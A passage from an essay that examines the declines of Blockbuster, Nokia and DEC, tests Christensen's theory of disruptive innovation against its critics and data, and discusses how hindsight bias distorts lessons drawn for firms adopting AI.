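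Christian's *Blockbuster's largest shareholder calls Blockbuster worst investment ever made* quotes Icahn, who also lists debt first and adds too many stores, Netflix's better business model, Redbox's rental kiosks and digital delivery. As a shareholder, Icahn had asked for cash. He had sold shares by the time of the bankruptcy in September 2010, but the Dallas Observer's *Carl Icahn Can't Quit You, Blockbuster* reports that he held about a third of the senior debt, which made him a lender waiting for repayment.

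Even if Total Access had succeeded, it would only have delayed Blockbuster's decline. Its advantage was that customers could swap discs in stores, and streaming was about to make both the discs and the stores unnecessary. Apple and Amazon would have sold films online even if Netflix had never existed. With thousands of leased stores, Blockbuster would have had to shrink enormously, though it might still have owned a large subscription business.

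Hoffman's premise that Blockbuster's leaders refined the stores and neglected streaming is therefore mostly wrong. They tried streaming too early, then built a rival service that worried Netflix, and gave it up after a fight about money. The story is a decent warning about taking on debt before an expensive change of business, and about shareholders who want their cash back halfway through. It is weak evidence that adopting the new technology would have been enough.

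IMD draws a different lesson from Blockbuster, that companies facing AI should collect data nobody else has. It claims that Blockbuster captured none of the information its customers gave it every day. That is hard to reconcile with the Cato Institute's account, in which the founder, David Cook, came from data management and used a predictive model to decide which films each store should stock. People add details that suit their lesson when they retell a story this well known, and IMD's essay also has Blockbuster's customers coming in to rent *Frozen*, a film from 2013.

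### What Nokia knew

Nokia sold half of the world's smartphones in 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone. By 2010 Nokia's share had fallen to 34%, and Apple's had risen from 3% to 16%. Nokia's market value fell from $156 billion in October 2007 to $7.5 billion in June 2012, according to INSEAD's *The Nokia Story* (2025). In 2013 Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft.

Executives usually explain Nokia's fall by its having worse technology than Apple, its complacency, or its leaders' failure to see the iPhone coming. The management scholars Quy Huy and Timo Vuori reject all three explanations in an article on Paul Writer.

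The last one is false. Nokia learned of the iPhone about a year before the launch and had fairly good specifications for it. An internal market review named the lack of touch screens as the company's biggest weakness. The chief executive, Olli-Pekka Kallasvuo, forwarded the message to his subordinates with the words "Please take action on this", and a colleague remembers him raising the subject at every executive meeting. Even so, Nokia did not release its first touchscreen phone until October 2008, and did not have a high-end, touch-only phone to match the iPhone until October 2010.

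These details come from *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2015), a study of what caused the delay. Between 2012 and 2014, Vuori and Huy conducted 76 interviews with Nokia's top managers, middle managers and engineers, and with outside experts. They concluded that fear had stopped top and middle managers from telling each other the truth.

Nokia's top managers were afraid of Apple, Google and the stock market. They pressed for new phones quickly but did not tell the people below them how bad things were. One said he could not admit in public that Symbian, Nokia's operating system, was no good, because he feared this would hurt sales. Middle managers were mostly afraid of their bosses, some of whom shouted and pounded tables. These managers promised dates they privately thought impossible, and hid the delays. One recalled supervisors asking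 for data points on a chart to be moved to give a better impression.

Few of Nokia's top managers knew enough about software to notice how late its products were. One remembered that products running a year or two late were always said to be "one or two months" away, so nobody began the improvements that would have taken six months. Nokia kept putting people and money into new models and never gave its Symbian operating system the overhaul it needed.

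Vuori and Huy tried to guard against faulty memories by asking people at different levels about the same events and looking for documents from the time, including a book written in 2008 that described an "atmosphere of fear" at Nokia. They also sent their findings to 331 managers and invited disagreement. Only 37 replied, of whom 34 confirmed the main findings. Every interview took place after Nokia's fall, when it was much more respectable for a middle manager to have been frightened than incompetent.

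Apple is an awkward comparison for Vuori and Huy's theory because, as they concede in a footnote, Steve Jobs was also notorious for frightening his managers. They argue that Jobs understood the technology too well for anyone to mislead him about it. If so, fear alone was not enough to sink Nokia, and its leaders' ignorance of software was a major cause.

### Too much change

*The curse of agility* (Lamberg, Lubinaitė and colleagues, 2019) studied the same years and reached almost the opposite conclusion, that Nokia "just tried to do too much in a short period of time". It drew on interviews with 28 former executives and industry experts, as well as annual reports, company magazines and hundreds of press articles.

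Nokia had seven operating systems in use or development at some point after the iPhone appeared, many of them incompatible with one another. By one account, it kept Symbian for too long and dropped Maemo too fast. Maemo already ran on phones that Nokia was selling, but in 2010 the company moved its developers to MeeGo, a new joint project with Intel. A year later it gave up MeeGo as its main plan and adopted Microsoft's Windows Phone.

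Nokia also adjusted its organization nearly every year. Staff had to work out who was in charge, and teams with rival systems fought over resources. The managers made these changes on principle, because Nokia was a showcase for "strategic agility", the ability to change direction quickly. Kallasvuo said in 2006 that "Being fast is significantly more important than foreseeing what happens in the market." Over the same period the company spent almost €19 billion buying back its own shares.

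Lamberg and colleagues think that Nokia chose the worst possible moment to reorganize itself and experiment with many technologies at once, and that its old routines for developing phones would have let it respond to Apple faster. They don't think agility is always harmful, but their finding is uncomfortable because much of the advice companies now get about AI is to be more agile.

They flatly deny that fear among middle managers cost Nokia its lead, and note that Huy had been studying fear in organizations long before he went to Nokia, "so the hammer existed before the nail". That is a fair point, but their own explanation has gaps too. They had no access to the company's archives, do not know why Nokia stopped Maemo, and assume rather than show how the reorganizations led to the bad technology choices.

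### One decline, ten explanations

By the end of 2018, Lamberg and colleagues had counted at least ten books, articles and reports offering specific explanations of Nokia's decline. In his memoirs, Jorma Ollila, who ran Nokia until 2006 and then chaired its board, blames his successor, Kallasvuo. Risto Siilasmaa, who succeeded Ollila as chairman, partly blames the stiff way Ollila ran the board. Other writers describe an evolutionary struggle that Nokia was always likely to lose, or attribute much of the decline to luck. The South China Morning Post's *Why the mighty fail* argues that the company was in a strategic crisis before Apple or Google entered the market.

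Some of these accounts can be combined. Vuori and Huy mention managers who had to reapply for their own jobs after a reorganization, so constant change may have produced some of the fear. But *The anatomy and causal structure of a corporate myth* (2014), a study of how authors have explained Nokia's history, concludes that combining explanations does not make any one of them more valid.

The practical lessons also conflict. If Vuori and Huy are right, Nokia needed leaders who understood software and managers who could safely report bad news, but if Lamberg and colleagues are right, it needed to pick one system and stop reorganizing. A writer on AI can use the first account, in which Nokia was paralyzed, to argue that firms must change faster, or the second, in which it was frantic, to warn against haste.

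Nokia's competitors also lost ground, which helps a little in explaining its decline. Motorola's share of all mobile phones fell from 14% in 2007 to 2% in 2010, and Sony Ericsson's fell from 9% to 3%. Nokia's chairman and organizational structure can't explain those losses. Something about the market hurt the old phone makers in general, probably the shift Vuori and Huy describe from radio technology, which these companies were good at, to software, which they were not.

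Samsung was the exception. It adopted Google's Android system and prospered, and Nokia might have done the same. Nokia's managers rejected Android because they did not want the company to merely make hardware for someone else's system. That looks like a mistake now. Android would have given Nokia a competitive operating system, but it would not have guaranteed a profit. Motorola, Sony Ericsson and LG also sold Android phones, and LG stopped making phones in 2021.

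Nokia is still in business. Vuori and Huy (2022), in *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making*, describe how it moved from phones to network equipment between 2007 and 2013. They attribute this partly to people around the top managers, who helped the managers handle their emotions while weighing their options. Nokia in those years is therefore a case study in both failed and successful adaptation.

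Nokia's leaders saw the threat early and demanded a response, but that was not enough, because they did not know what their own engineers could build. This narrow lesson is the safest one to draw from the case, and it might reasonably apply to an executive who orders a rapid switch to AI and hears only good news about it. We cannot tell from the case which of Nokia's internal problems was decisive.

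### Digital Equipment

DEC, the company Nadella finds haunting, began as an entrant. Ken Olsen co-founded it in 1957, and its minicomputers let laboratories and offices have their own computer for far less than the price of an IBM mainframe. By the late 1980s it was the second-largest computer company in the world, with more than 120,000 employees.

DEC was selling personal computers by 1982, a year after IBM, although it is usually accused of having ignored them. People often quote Olsen's 1977 remark that nobody had a reason to want a computer at home, but he later explained that he had meant a computer that ran the house. DEC launched three mutually incompatible lines at once, the Rainbow, the Professional and the DECmate II. The Rainbow could run Microsoft's operating system, but not much of the software written for the IBM PC. Customers wanted that software, so they bought IBM's machines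 or close copies from companies such as Compaq.

Several DEC teams were working on RISC chips by the mid-1980s, so Firstpost's charge that the company could not embrace them is also wrong as stated. The company merged the teams' efforts into a project called PRISM. But DEC's VAX computers were selling very well, and groups inside the company disagreed about what should replace them. Management cancelled PRISM in 1988. The project's leader, Dave Cutler, went to Microsoft that year, several colleagues followed, and they built Windows NT there.

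DEC then bought RISC chips from MIPS for some of its workstations, and in 1992 it released its own, the Alpha, which was among the fastest microprocessors in the world for much of the 1990s. But by 1992 Sun Microsystems and Hewlett-Packard had been selling RISC machines for years, and software companies had little reason to adapt their programs to a new chip with few users. Intel could spread the cost of its designs and factories over tens of millions of PCs a year, while DEC had to recover the cost of the Alpha from far fewer machines.

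Digital Equipment lost $2.8 billion in its 1992 financial year, and Olsen left. His successor, Robert Palmer, cut tens of thousands of jobs and sold businesses including disk drives and databases. In 1998 Compaq, which had made its name with copies of the IBM PC, bought what was left for $9.6 billion.

In *DEC Is Dead, Long Live DEC* (2003), Edgar Schein, an organizational psychologist who had advised DEC for decades, blamed its culture. Engineers fought for their own projects and the company was bad at stopping any of them, which had worked well when it was small. That would explain why DEC had three incompatible personal computers and several rival chip projects. It explains less well why Wang, Data General and Prime, which also made minicomputers in Massachusetts, disappeared as independent companies. Cheap microprocessors were destroying the minicomputer market, whatever the culture of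 the companies in it. Hewlett-Packard also made minicomputers and survived, but it had a printer business as well.

This history makes the simple lesson about embracing new technology less useful for Microsoft. DEC had good RISC technology twice, and it did not save the company. Nadella's detail about the laboratory comes closer to what went wrong, although Cutler left mainly because of a cancelled project rather than layoffs. An $80 billion plan for data centers protects a company against having too little computing power, but not against backing the wrong internal project or losing the people who were working on the right one.

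## Does the theory of disruptive innovation predict which firms fail?

Kodak, Blockbuster, Nokia and DEC got into trouble for different reasons, but the theory of disruptive innovation is supposed to explain such failures in general. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, introduced it in the 1990s. In his terms, a disruptive innovation is a product that starts out worse by the usual measures, serves customers whom established firms neglect, and improves until it takes the main market. If the theory could predict which firms will fail, it would give us a reason to expect the same result next time, which a single story does not.

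Christensen developed the theory by studying makers of hard disk drives. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he writes that a friend recommended the industry because its generations are short, which is also why geneticists study fruit flies. Of the seventeen firms that made disk drives in 1976, all except IBM's operation had failed or sold out to another company by 1995.

### How small disk drives displaced large ones

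Christensen used a database of every disk drive that any company introduced between 1975 and 1994 to test his first guess, that the leading firms had failed to keep up with technical change. The guess was wrong, because established firms had led every change that gave their existing customers more of what they already wanted. Christensen calls these changes sustaining innovations. Some were very difficult, and IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million developing a new kind of read-write head. A series of much simpler changes, which made drives smaller, ruined the leaders.

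In the 1970s most disk drives had 14-inch disks and went into mainframe computers. The capacity a typical mainframe needed grew by about 15% a year, but the capacity of new 14-inch drives grew by 22%. Drive makers were therefore gradually giving typical customers more capacity than they could use, which Christensen calls overshooting.

Between 1978 and 1980, entrants such as Shugart Associates and Quantum brought out 8-inch drives that held 10 to 40 megabytes. Mainframe makers wanted 300 to 400 megabytes, so they had no use for these drives. The entrants sold them to minicomputer makers, including DEC, for whom 14-inch drives were too big and too expensive. The 14-inch firms could easily have built 8-inch drives, which mostly used standard parts, but their customers told them they didn't want any.

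The capacity of 8-inch drives then grew by more than 40% a year. Suppose a new drive starts with a quarter of the capacity mainframe users need, and their needs grow by 15% a year. Its capacity rises relative to those needs by about 22% a year (1.40 divided by 1.15), so it catches up in about seven years. Smaller mainframes needed less capacity, so 8-inch drives met their needs sooner, by the mid-1980s. By then 8-inch drives also cost less per megabyte than 14-inch drives. Two-thirds of the 14-inch firms never introduced an 8-inch model, and the rest were about two years late. Christensen writes that every 14-inch maker eventually left the industry, but he must mean the independent ones, since IBM survived.

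Much the same happened with the next size down. In 1981 a typical 5.25-inch drive cost $2,000 and weighed 6 pounds, while an 8-inch drive cost $3,000 and weighed 21 pounds. But the smaller drive held a sixth as much, took five times as long to find data, and cost four times as much per megabyte. It suited the new desktop computers but not minicomputers.

Seagate, which had introduced the 5.25-inch drive, later fell behind in the same way. Its engineers had working 3.5-inch prototypes in early 1985, two years before its competitor Conner Peripherals began selling 3.5-inch drives. Seagate showed the prototypes to customers such as IBM, who wanted 40 or 60 megabytes for their next desktop machines. The prototypes held 20, so Seagate's executives cancelled the project. Conner sold its drives mainly for portable computers and took in $113 million in its first year. Seagate began shipping 3.5-inch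 drives in 1988, but by 1991 it had sold almost none to makers of portable computers.

Seagate's managers asked their customers what they wanted, got an accurate answer and acted on it. Nobody in this account is lazy or ignorant, and that is the most original part of the theory. People who use the theory to accuse a company of complacency have dropped that part.

The theory is also harder to use for forecasting because most entrants failed too. According to Christensen's chapter, 129 firms joined the industry between 1976 and 1995, and 109 of them failed. Rodime, the Scottish company that developed the first 3.5-inch drive, left the market in 1991.

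Smaller disk drives were not always disruptive. The entrant Prairietek launched a 2.5-inch drive in 1989, but the incumbent Conner had 95% of that market by the end of 1990, and Prairietek went bankrupt the following year. Christensen classifies the 2.5-inch drive as a sustaining innovation because Conner's existing customers made laptops and wanted smaller drives. This fits his definition, but it means that a forecaster has to know what the incumbents' customers will want before using the theory to make a prediction.

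### Lepore's attack on the evidence

In June 2014 the historian Jill Lepore attacked the theory in *The New Yorker*. She reread the four industries that Christensen had relied on most, which Slate (2014) lists as disk drives, mechanical excavators, department stores and steel, and in each of them she found facts that did not fit. (She also objected to applying the theory to schools, churches and hospitals, writing that "People aren't disk drives", as Crooked Timber's *Lepore on disruption* (2014) quotes her.)

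Seagate was Lepore's best example. Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds* quotes her as writing that the company "was not felled by disruption" and that its sales doubled between 1989 and 1990, to $2.4 billion. Some of that growth probably came from buying Control Data's disk-drive business in 1989. But a firm that is buying its competitors has not been ruined, and Seagate bought another, Conner, in 1996. Christensen's chapter describes Seagate as missing the first market for a new product, not as failing. That is a much milder result than his book's subtitle, *When New Technologies Cause Great Firms to Fail*, suggests.

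Lepore also objected to how Christensen measured success. Christensen counted a disk-drive firm as successful if its revenue reached $50 million, in 1987 dollars, in any one year between 1977 and 1989, whatever happened to it afterward. Rodime probably counted as a success by that test.

Michael Raynor, Christensen's co-author on the sequel, *The Innovator's Solution*, answered Lepore in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*. He argued that every business eventually fails, so any definition of success has to be arbitrary, and that Lepore never showed that a different threshold would change the results. He is right about that, but reaching the threshold only shows that an entrant grew to a certain size, and readers of a book about great firms failing might reasonably assume that the winners lasted.

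Lepore and Raynor made different but compatible points about steel. She pointed out that US Steel, the supposed victim of disruption, was still the largest American producer. He compared its growth with that of Nucor, an entrant that began with cheap reinforcing bars. In 1966 US Steel had revenue of $4.4 billion and Nucor had $21 million, but by 2012 both had a little over $19 billion.

Raynor was content with that result, because he holds that disruption "is not a theory of failure but of success". He says it describes a way for an entrant to get into a market, which doesn't require any incumbent to go bankrupt. He notes that no major American landline company went bankrupt because of mobile phones. This is a reasonable defense of the theory, but most people cite Christensen to show that an established company will die, and on Raynor's account the theory doesn't predict that.

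Christensen himself replied more angrily, calling the article "a criminal act of dishonesty", according to Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*. Kennedy (2020), in *When Clayton Christensen and Jill Lepore tangled over 'disruption theory'*, adds that Christensen thought it was hardly his fault if people overused and misunderstood the word "disruption".

The popular version of the theory is open to Lepore's charge of circular reasoning. In a passage reprinted in Longreads' *which kind of failure are you* (2014), she describes believers who think that if a company fails "it must be because it didn't disrupt". People argue this way about Kodak when they treat its bankruptcy as proof that it ignored digital cameras. Christensen denied making the mistake himself. In 2006 he promised an apology and a retraction to any critic who could point to a place where he had called something disruptive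 only after seeing the outcome.

Neither Lepore's evidence nor Christensen's could settle whether the pattern in disk drives was real. In *A Note about Sources*, Lepore (2014) lists mainly company histories, press reports and oral histories for the industry. Such sources can show that Seagate survived, but not how incumbents behaved as a group. Christensen had data on the whole industry, but Lepore had given readers reason to doubt his summary of it.

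### Why the incumbents waited

The economist Mitsuru Igami went back to the trade reports on disk drives and digitized 1,378 yearly records of 178 firms. The records fit the pattern the theory describes. According to an early draft, Igami (2013), only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next size of drive, and those that did moved roughly two years after the entrants.

One possible reason Igami considered is cannibalization, which means that a firm's new product takes sales from its old one. Suppose an incumbent earns $10 million a year from old drives and would earn $13 million if it sold both kinds. The new drive would add only $3 million. An entrant with no old sales to lose could earn $6 million from the same drive, so its incentive is twice as large. Preemption, by contrast, gives an incumbent a reason to move early, because doing so may discourage others from entering. Costs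 could favor either side, since a big old firm may be slow and bureaucratic or may have years of useful research behind it.

To separate these causes, Igami modeled the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, in which Seagate fell behind. He first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers substituted one size for the other, and from this how much profit each kind of firm could expect. He then estimated the cost of innovating that best explained when firms entered, switched or quit. Finally, he simulated the industry with firms that ignored one of the incentives, to see how much of the delay disappeared.

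The published version of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2017) attributes at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants to cannibalization. Cannibalization outweighed the incumbents' strong motive to preempt rivals and their substantial cost advantage, both of which should have made them move first. If bureaucracy had been the main problem, the incumbents' innovation costs should have been higher than the entrants', but they were lower.

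These results support Christensen's description of what happened but cast doubt on his explanation. He thought people made too much of cannibalization, since the smaller drives first sold in new markets, where they took no sales from the larger drives. Igami's estimates suggest that the incumbents were protecting profits worth protecting. Advising a firm in that position to disrupt itself could be a mistake, because it may serve its shareholders best by selling the old product for as long as it can, even if this means the firm eventually disappears.

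The model assumes that firms correctly anticipate how the market will develop. In such a model, managers who failed to see what was coming could look like managers who had calculated that waiting was profitable. Igami's figure is good evidence that waiting could be profitable, but weaker evidence about what Seagate's executives were thinking.

### Do Christensen's other examples fit the theory?

Disk drives are an extreme case, as Christensen himself said, so it matters whether the theory works elsewhere. Andrew King, a strategy professor at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested it on 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor had chosen to discuss in their two books. They questioned at least one expert on each case, such as a historian of meatpacking or the head of medical imaging at a large hospital, and published the results in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive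 Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015).

King and Baatartogtokh broke the theory into four elements and asked experts about them, without mentioning disruption until the end of each conversation. They asked, for instance, whether products had been improving faster than most customers could absorb, and whether leading firms had then floundered, which they defined as losing significant market share. If two experts on the same case disagreed about an element, the researchers counted it as present, which favored the theory.

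| Element of the theory | Cases where experts found it (of 77) | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving their products | 53 | Local butchers, whose tools had not changed for decades before the big meatpackers arrived |
| The improvement overshot customers' needs | 17 | Surgery before endoscopy |
| Incumbents could have responded but did not | 47 | Timber companies facing competition from plastics |
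| Incumbents floundered | 48 | Traditional law schools, which serve a different market from online ones |
| All four | 7 | |

Overshooting customers' needs had the least support, although it is supposed to create the opening for the entrant. When King and Baatartogtokh asked a doctor whether surgery had exceeded patients' needs, the doctor wondered what that would mean: "too little risk of death?" Even in computing, where they had expected to find overshooting, the experts said it was uncommon because customers kept finding uses for the extra power.

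The seven cases with all four elements included Amazon, Salesforce.com and the accounting program QuickBooks. If the elements had been unrelated, four or five of the 77 cases would have had all four by chance, slightly fewer than the seven observed. But in Christensen's account each element leads to the next, so all four should have occurred together far more often.

The result for floundering is the most relevant to whether the theory predicts failure. In 29 of the 77 cases, the experts thought the incumbents had not even lost significant market share. Yet Christensen had said that disruptors displace the leaders "nearly every time", and he and Raynor wrote that disruptors "will ultimately crush the incumbents". Some of the new products helped the older firms, as credit scoring helped business lenders.

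When incumbents did struggle, King and Baatartogtokh found other causes that explained many of the cases at least as well as disruption did. Some firms already had heavy costs from old commitments. American steel companies, for example, had promised pensions and health care that they could not afford once foreign competition arrived. Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, doubted that anyone could have saved Bethlehem Steel.

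In at least 40% of the cases, changing conditions made large scale more important and left room for fewer firms. Railroads and refrigerated cars let a few big slaughterhouses supply the whole country. Online bookselling had a similar effect on Borders, which couldn't cover the cost of its superstores if it lost many customers to Amazon.

In at least 30% of the cases, the entrants may have won largely because there were so many of them. Suppose that 3 incumbents and 50 entrants try out new business models, and that each incumbent has a 20% chance of finding a good one and each entrant only 5%. On average, 2.5 entrants and 0.6 incumbents will succeed. About four-fifths of the winners will be entrants, even though each incumbent was four times as likely to succeed. King and Baatartogtokh give fast food after the Second World War and the early internet as examples. The number of entrants may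 also partly explain what happened in disk drives, where there were 129.

One expert who had studied small disk drives said that firms with the right abilities tended to adopt disruptive innovations, while weaker ones made what they could from the old market. "On average," he said, "managers make the right choices." That fits well with Igami's finding that firms could profit by waiting.

### What the 77 cases can't show

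King and Baatartogtokh consulted only 79 experts, so most of their 77 verdicts rest on one person's opinion. Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School made this complaint in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, a set of replies by him, Bienenstock and Zuckerman. He also objected that the theory has more than four elements, though adding conditions could only have reduced the number of cases that met them all. The experts were judging events whose outcome they already knew, some more than a century old, and had to answer yes or no to questions about what most customers could absorb. King and Baatartogtokh reply that a few random mistakes would not change the overall picture. This seems right for overshooting, which was missing in 60 cases, but less so for the count of seven cases that met all four conditions, because one wrong answer out of four removes a case from it.

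The economist Joshua Gans had more fundamental objections, in *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* on Digitopoly. The theory is about well-run firms that are improving their products, so he would exclude the 24 cases without such firms rather than count them against it. He would also ignore overshooting as a side issue and replace "floundered" with something closer to a blow from which a firm never recovers. One of the study's authors replied that overshooting cannot be dropped, since it explains why incumbents neglect the customers whom entrants then win. The same author added that Christensen and Raynor had handpicked all 77 cases, so the theory should have done well on them.

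Gans's first suggestion would help the theory, and his last would probably hurt it, since fewer firms collapse than lose market share. Neither would make the study a test of prediction, because Christensen and Raynor chose cases in which they thought disruption had happened. Such a test would start with firms that faced a disruptive product, whether or not they failed, and compare their failure rate with that of similar firms that faced none.

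### The theory's record as a forecaster

Several of Christensen's best-known forecasts were wrong, even one about disk drives, the industry he knew best. In 1995 he and Joseph Bower warned that disk-drive companies were ignoring the new 1.8-inch drive in an "eerily familiar" way. When Gary Marks, a marketing executive at Conner, publicly disagreed, they told him he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". Christensen still treated the 1.8-inch drive as disruptive in his book two years later, noting that entrants controlled 98% of its $130 million market. But by 2015, according to King and Baatartogtokh, the 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry and nobody made 1.8-inch drives.

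In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace X-rays and other radiation imaging. Radiation imaging improved faster, and ultrasound remained a specialized tool, used in pregnancy, for example. An entrant can't catch up with what customers need if the older technology keeps pulling ahead in ways they value.

Christensen also coauthored a teaching case about a start-up with a camera as thin as a credit card. The start-up's managers hoped that the big companies would ignore the camera, as the theory suggests they would. But an established competitor noticed it, brought out a better one and drove the start-up out of the market.

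The most famous mistake was Christensen's 2007 prediction that the iPhone would not succeed. In Stratechery's *Critiquing Disruption Theory*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson attributes the error to a second version of the theory that Christensen had added by then, in which cheaper products become good enough and buyers stop paying extra for the best one. Thompson thinks this works for businesses, which compare measurable features and prices, but not for consumers, who also pay for qualities that are hard to measure. He still accepts the original version, based on disk drives, and thought that tablets were disrupting Microsoft's Windows in the same way. That forecast hasn't done well either, since most office workers still use PCs.

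Raynor classifies the iPhone as a sustaining innovation because Apple went straight for the existing phone makers' best customers. Its success doesn't contradict his claim, which is only that disruptive entrants are more likely to succeed than others. But on his classification, Nokia, a standard example of a disrupted company, lost to the kind of product that the theory expects incumbents to beat.

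Some of the evidence against the theory is weak. Lepore cites the Disruptive Growth Fund, which opened in 2000, just as the dot-com boom was ending, and closed in 2002. Raynor replies that Christensen neither launched nor managed the fund, and that nobody has shown its managers chose disruptive companies.

Raynor also ran his own tests, in which he gave business students and executives descriptions of new businesses that the chip maker Intel had launched and asked them to predict which had succeeded. Using the theory improved their accuracy "by up to 50 percent". This is the right kind of test, because it covers a whole portfolio, including failures, and participants had to classify each business without knowing the result. But "up to" describes the best result, and a 50% improvement could mean going from 10 correct answers in 100 to 15, or from 40 to 60. The tests also concerned the success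 of new ventures, so the theory may help an investor choose among start-ups, but the tests don't show whether it can predict which established companies will fail.

King and Christopher Tucci had already tested the theory quantitatively and found that it had limited predictive power, in articles that Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory* dates to 1999 and 2001. Scholars have also not agreed on what the theory is. Konno (2026) closely examined 149 documents about it and still found it necessary to propose a new definition.

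King and Baatartogtokh would keep the theory as "a warning rather than a prediction", and the evidence supports them. Seagate overlooked an important product because its best customers didn't want it, and other companies could make the same mistake. A manager can check for it by asking who is buying the inferior new product, how fast it is improving, and whether the firm's own customers will eventually find it good enough. One of the business professors they interviewed asks "Where is the improvement curve?" when students call everything a disruption.

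The same question applies when someone cites Christensen against a company that has been slow to adopt AI. If the company's best customers are already asking for AI, then AI is a sustaining innovation for that company. In the disk drive industry, incumbents led every sustaining innovation.

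## How do hindsight and the choice of famous failures distort the lesson?

Even an accurate disruption story can teach the wrong lesson, for two reasons. People who know how a story ended tend to think the ending was easier to foresee than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. People also tend to retell a story because of how it ended, so the public hears about firms that hesitated and collapsed, and rarely about firms that hesitated and did fine. Reading Kodak's records more carefully would help with hindsight bias, but it wouldn't show how often other firms hesitated and did fine.

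### What people think they would have known

For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about. One was about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but fought bravely in mountains that suited them, and the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The four possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

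One group of students read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence, which presented a different outcome to each group as the true one, so three of those four read a false ending. All the students then estimated, from the description, how likely each outcome had been.

In one of Fischhoff's tests, students who weren't told how a war between the British and the Gurkhas ended gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. False endings had a similar effect, as students gave a Gurkha victory a 21% chance when they had no ending and 38% when they read that it had happened. Fischhoff ran six such tests with four outcomes each, and in all 24 comparisons students rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed important.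 Students who read of a British victory rated the officers' hard-won caution 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, compared with 4.1 among those who read of a Gurkha victory.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. Anyone who says that Kodak's managers should have seen digital photography coming is also guessing what other people could foresee without knowing the ending.

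People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and a colleague asked students to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. For events they believed had happened, 84% of the students asked after three to six months tended to remember giving higher odds than they really had, according to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence.

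Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people immediately combine the outcome with everything else they know and can't separate it out afterwards. Alternatively, he suggests, people may reason backwards from the outcome. That could hide the ways events might have gone differently, just as solving a maze backwards hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost. He also quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, who wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Steve Sasson's digital camera is a clear signal in hindsight, but in 1975 it was a crude prototype, and Kodak's new office copier looked like a much better bet.

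### How strong is the effect?

Hindsight bias is broadly supported by evidence, but the average effect is small. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's judgments. It also found that almanac-style general-knowledge questions, which some researchers use for convenience, can produce an unusually large effect.

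FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021 and found a fairly large effect, about 0.6 of a standard deviation. Pinto found no significant difference in 2024, and Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original experiment has "low replicability". Given the many studies in other settings, the bias is probably real, but there is less support for arguments that depend on it being large.

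A shift of ten points also can't make an unlikely event seem obvious. Only about 2% of Fischhoff's students who were told an ending called it certain. So hindsight bias alone probably doesn't explain why so many people think Kodak's fate was plain to see. The way people tell the story must also contribute. Fischhoff's students all read the same description, whereas someone writing about Kodak today can include the camera and leave out the copier. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians create an appearance of inevitability by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

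### One strategy case with different endings

In 1988 Bukszar and Connolly tested hindsight bias on a business case of the kind management students discuss in class. *Hindsight Bias And The Evaluation Of Strategic Performance* (Johnson, 2010) describes two studies of MBA students. In the first, the researchers randomly gave students one of three versions of a strategy case to prepare for their next class. The versions differed only in whether the decision turned out well, turned out badly, or had no stated result.

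In *Tackling the Monday Morning Quarterback*, Louie, Rajan and Sibley (2007) report that students who knew how a case had ended said what they would have predicted without that knowledge. The result, good or bad, seemed more obvious to them than to students who had to predict it. In the second study, which used only the good and bad endings, students could not ignore the outcome even when the researchers specifically warned them to. Those who read the happy ending thought the original decision less risky and more attractive, while those who read the unhappy one thought the decision process had been poor. Neither group discussion nor detailed factual material removed the effect.

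This is the closest experiment to what happens when someone teaches Kodak or Nokia as a lesson. It used students, and Johnson calls for research on professional strategists, who might compensate for the bias. Professional training gives doctors little protection from it. At some hospitals, a doctor works through a difficult case in front of colleagues before a pathologist reveals the correct diagnosis. Collins describes in *Hindsight* how many in the audience then decide that the diagnosis was easy and the presenter not very good, although the hospital picked the case because it was hard. Business school students who study a famous failure may likewise learn only that the managers were fools.

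Decision makers and observers remember decisions differently. Louie and colleagues report that decision makers tend to show hindsight bias when things went well ("I knew I would succeed") but not when they went badly ("My idea should have worked"). John Antioco's confidence that his online service would have saved Blockbuster fits this pattern. But Johnson cites a study by Cassar and Craig that found the opposite among founders of failed start-ups, who had given their ventures an 80% chance of success at the start but later remembered giving them about 50%. Managers interviewed after a company's fall, as Nokia's were, could therefore either understate or overstate how foreseeable it was.

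### Judging a decision by its result

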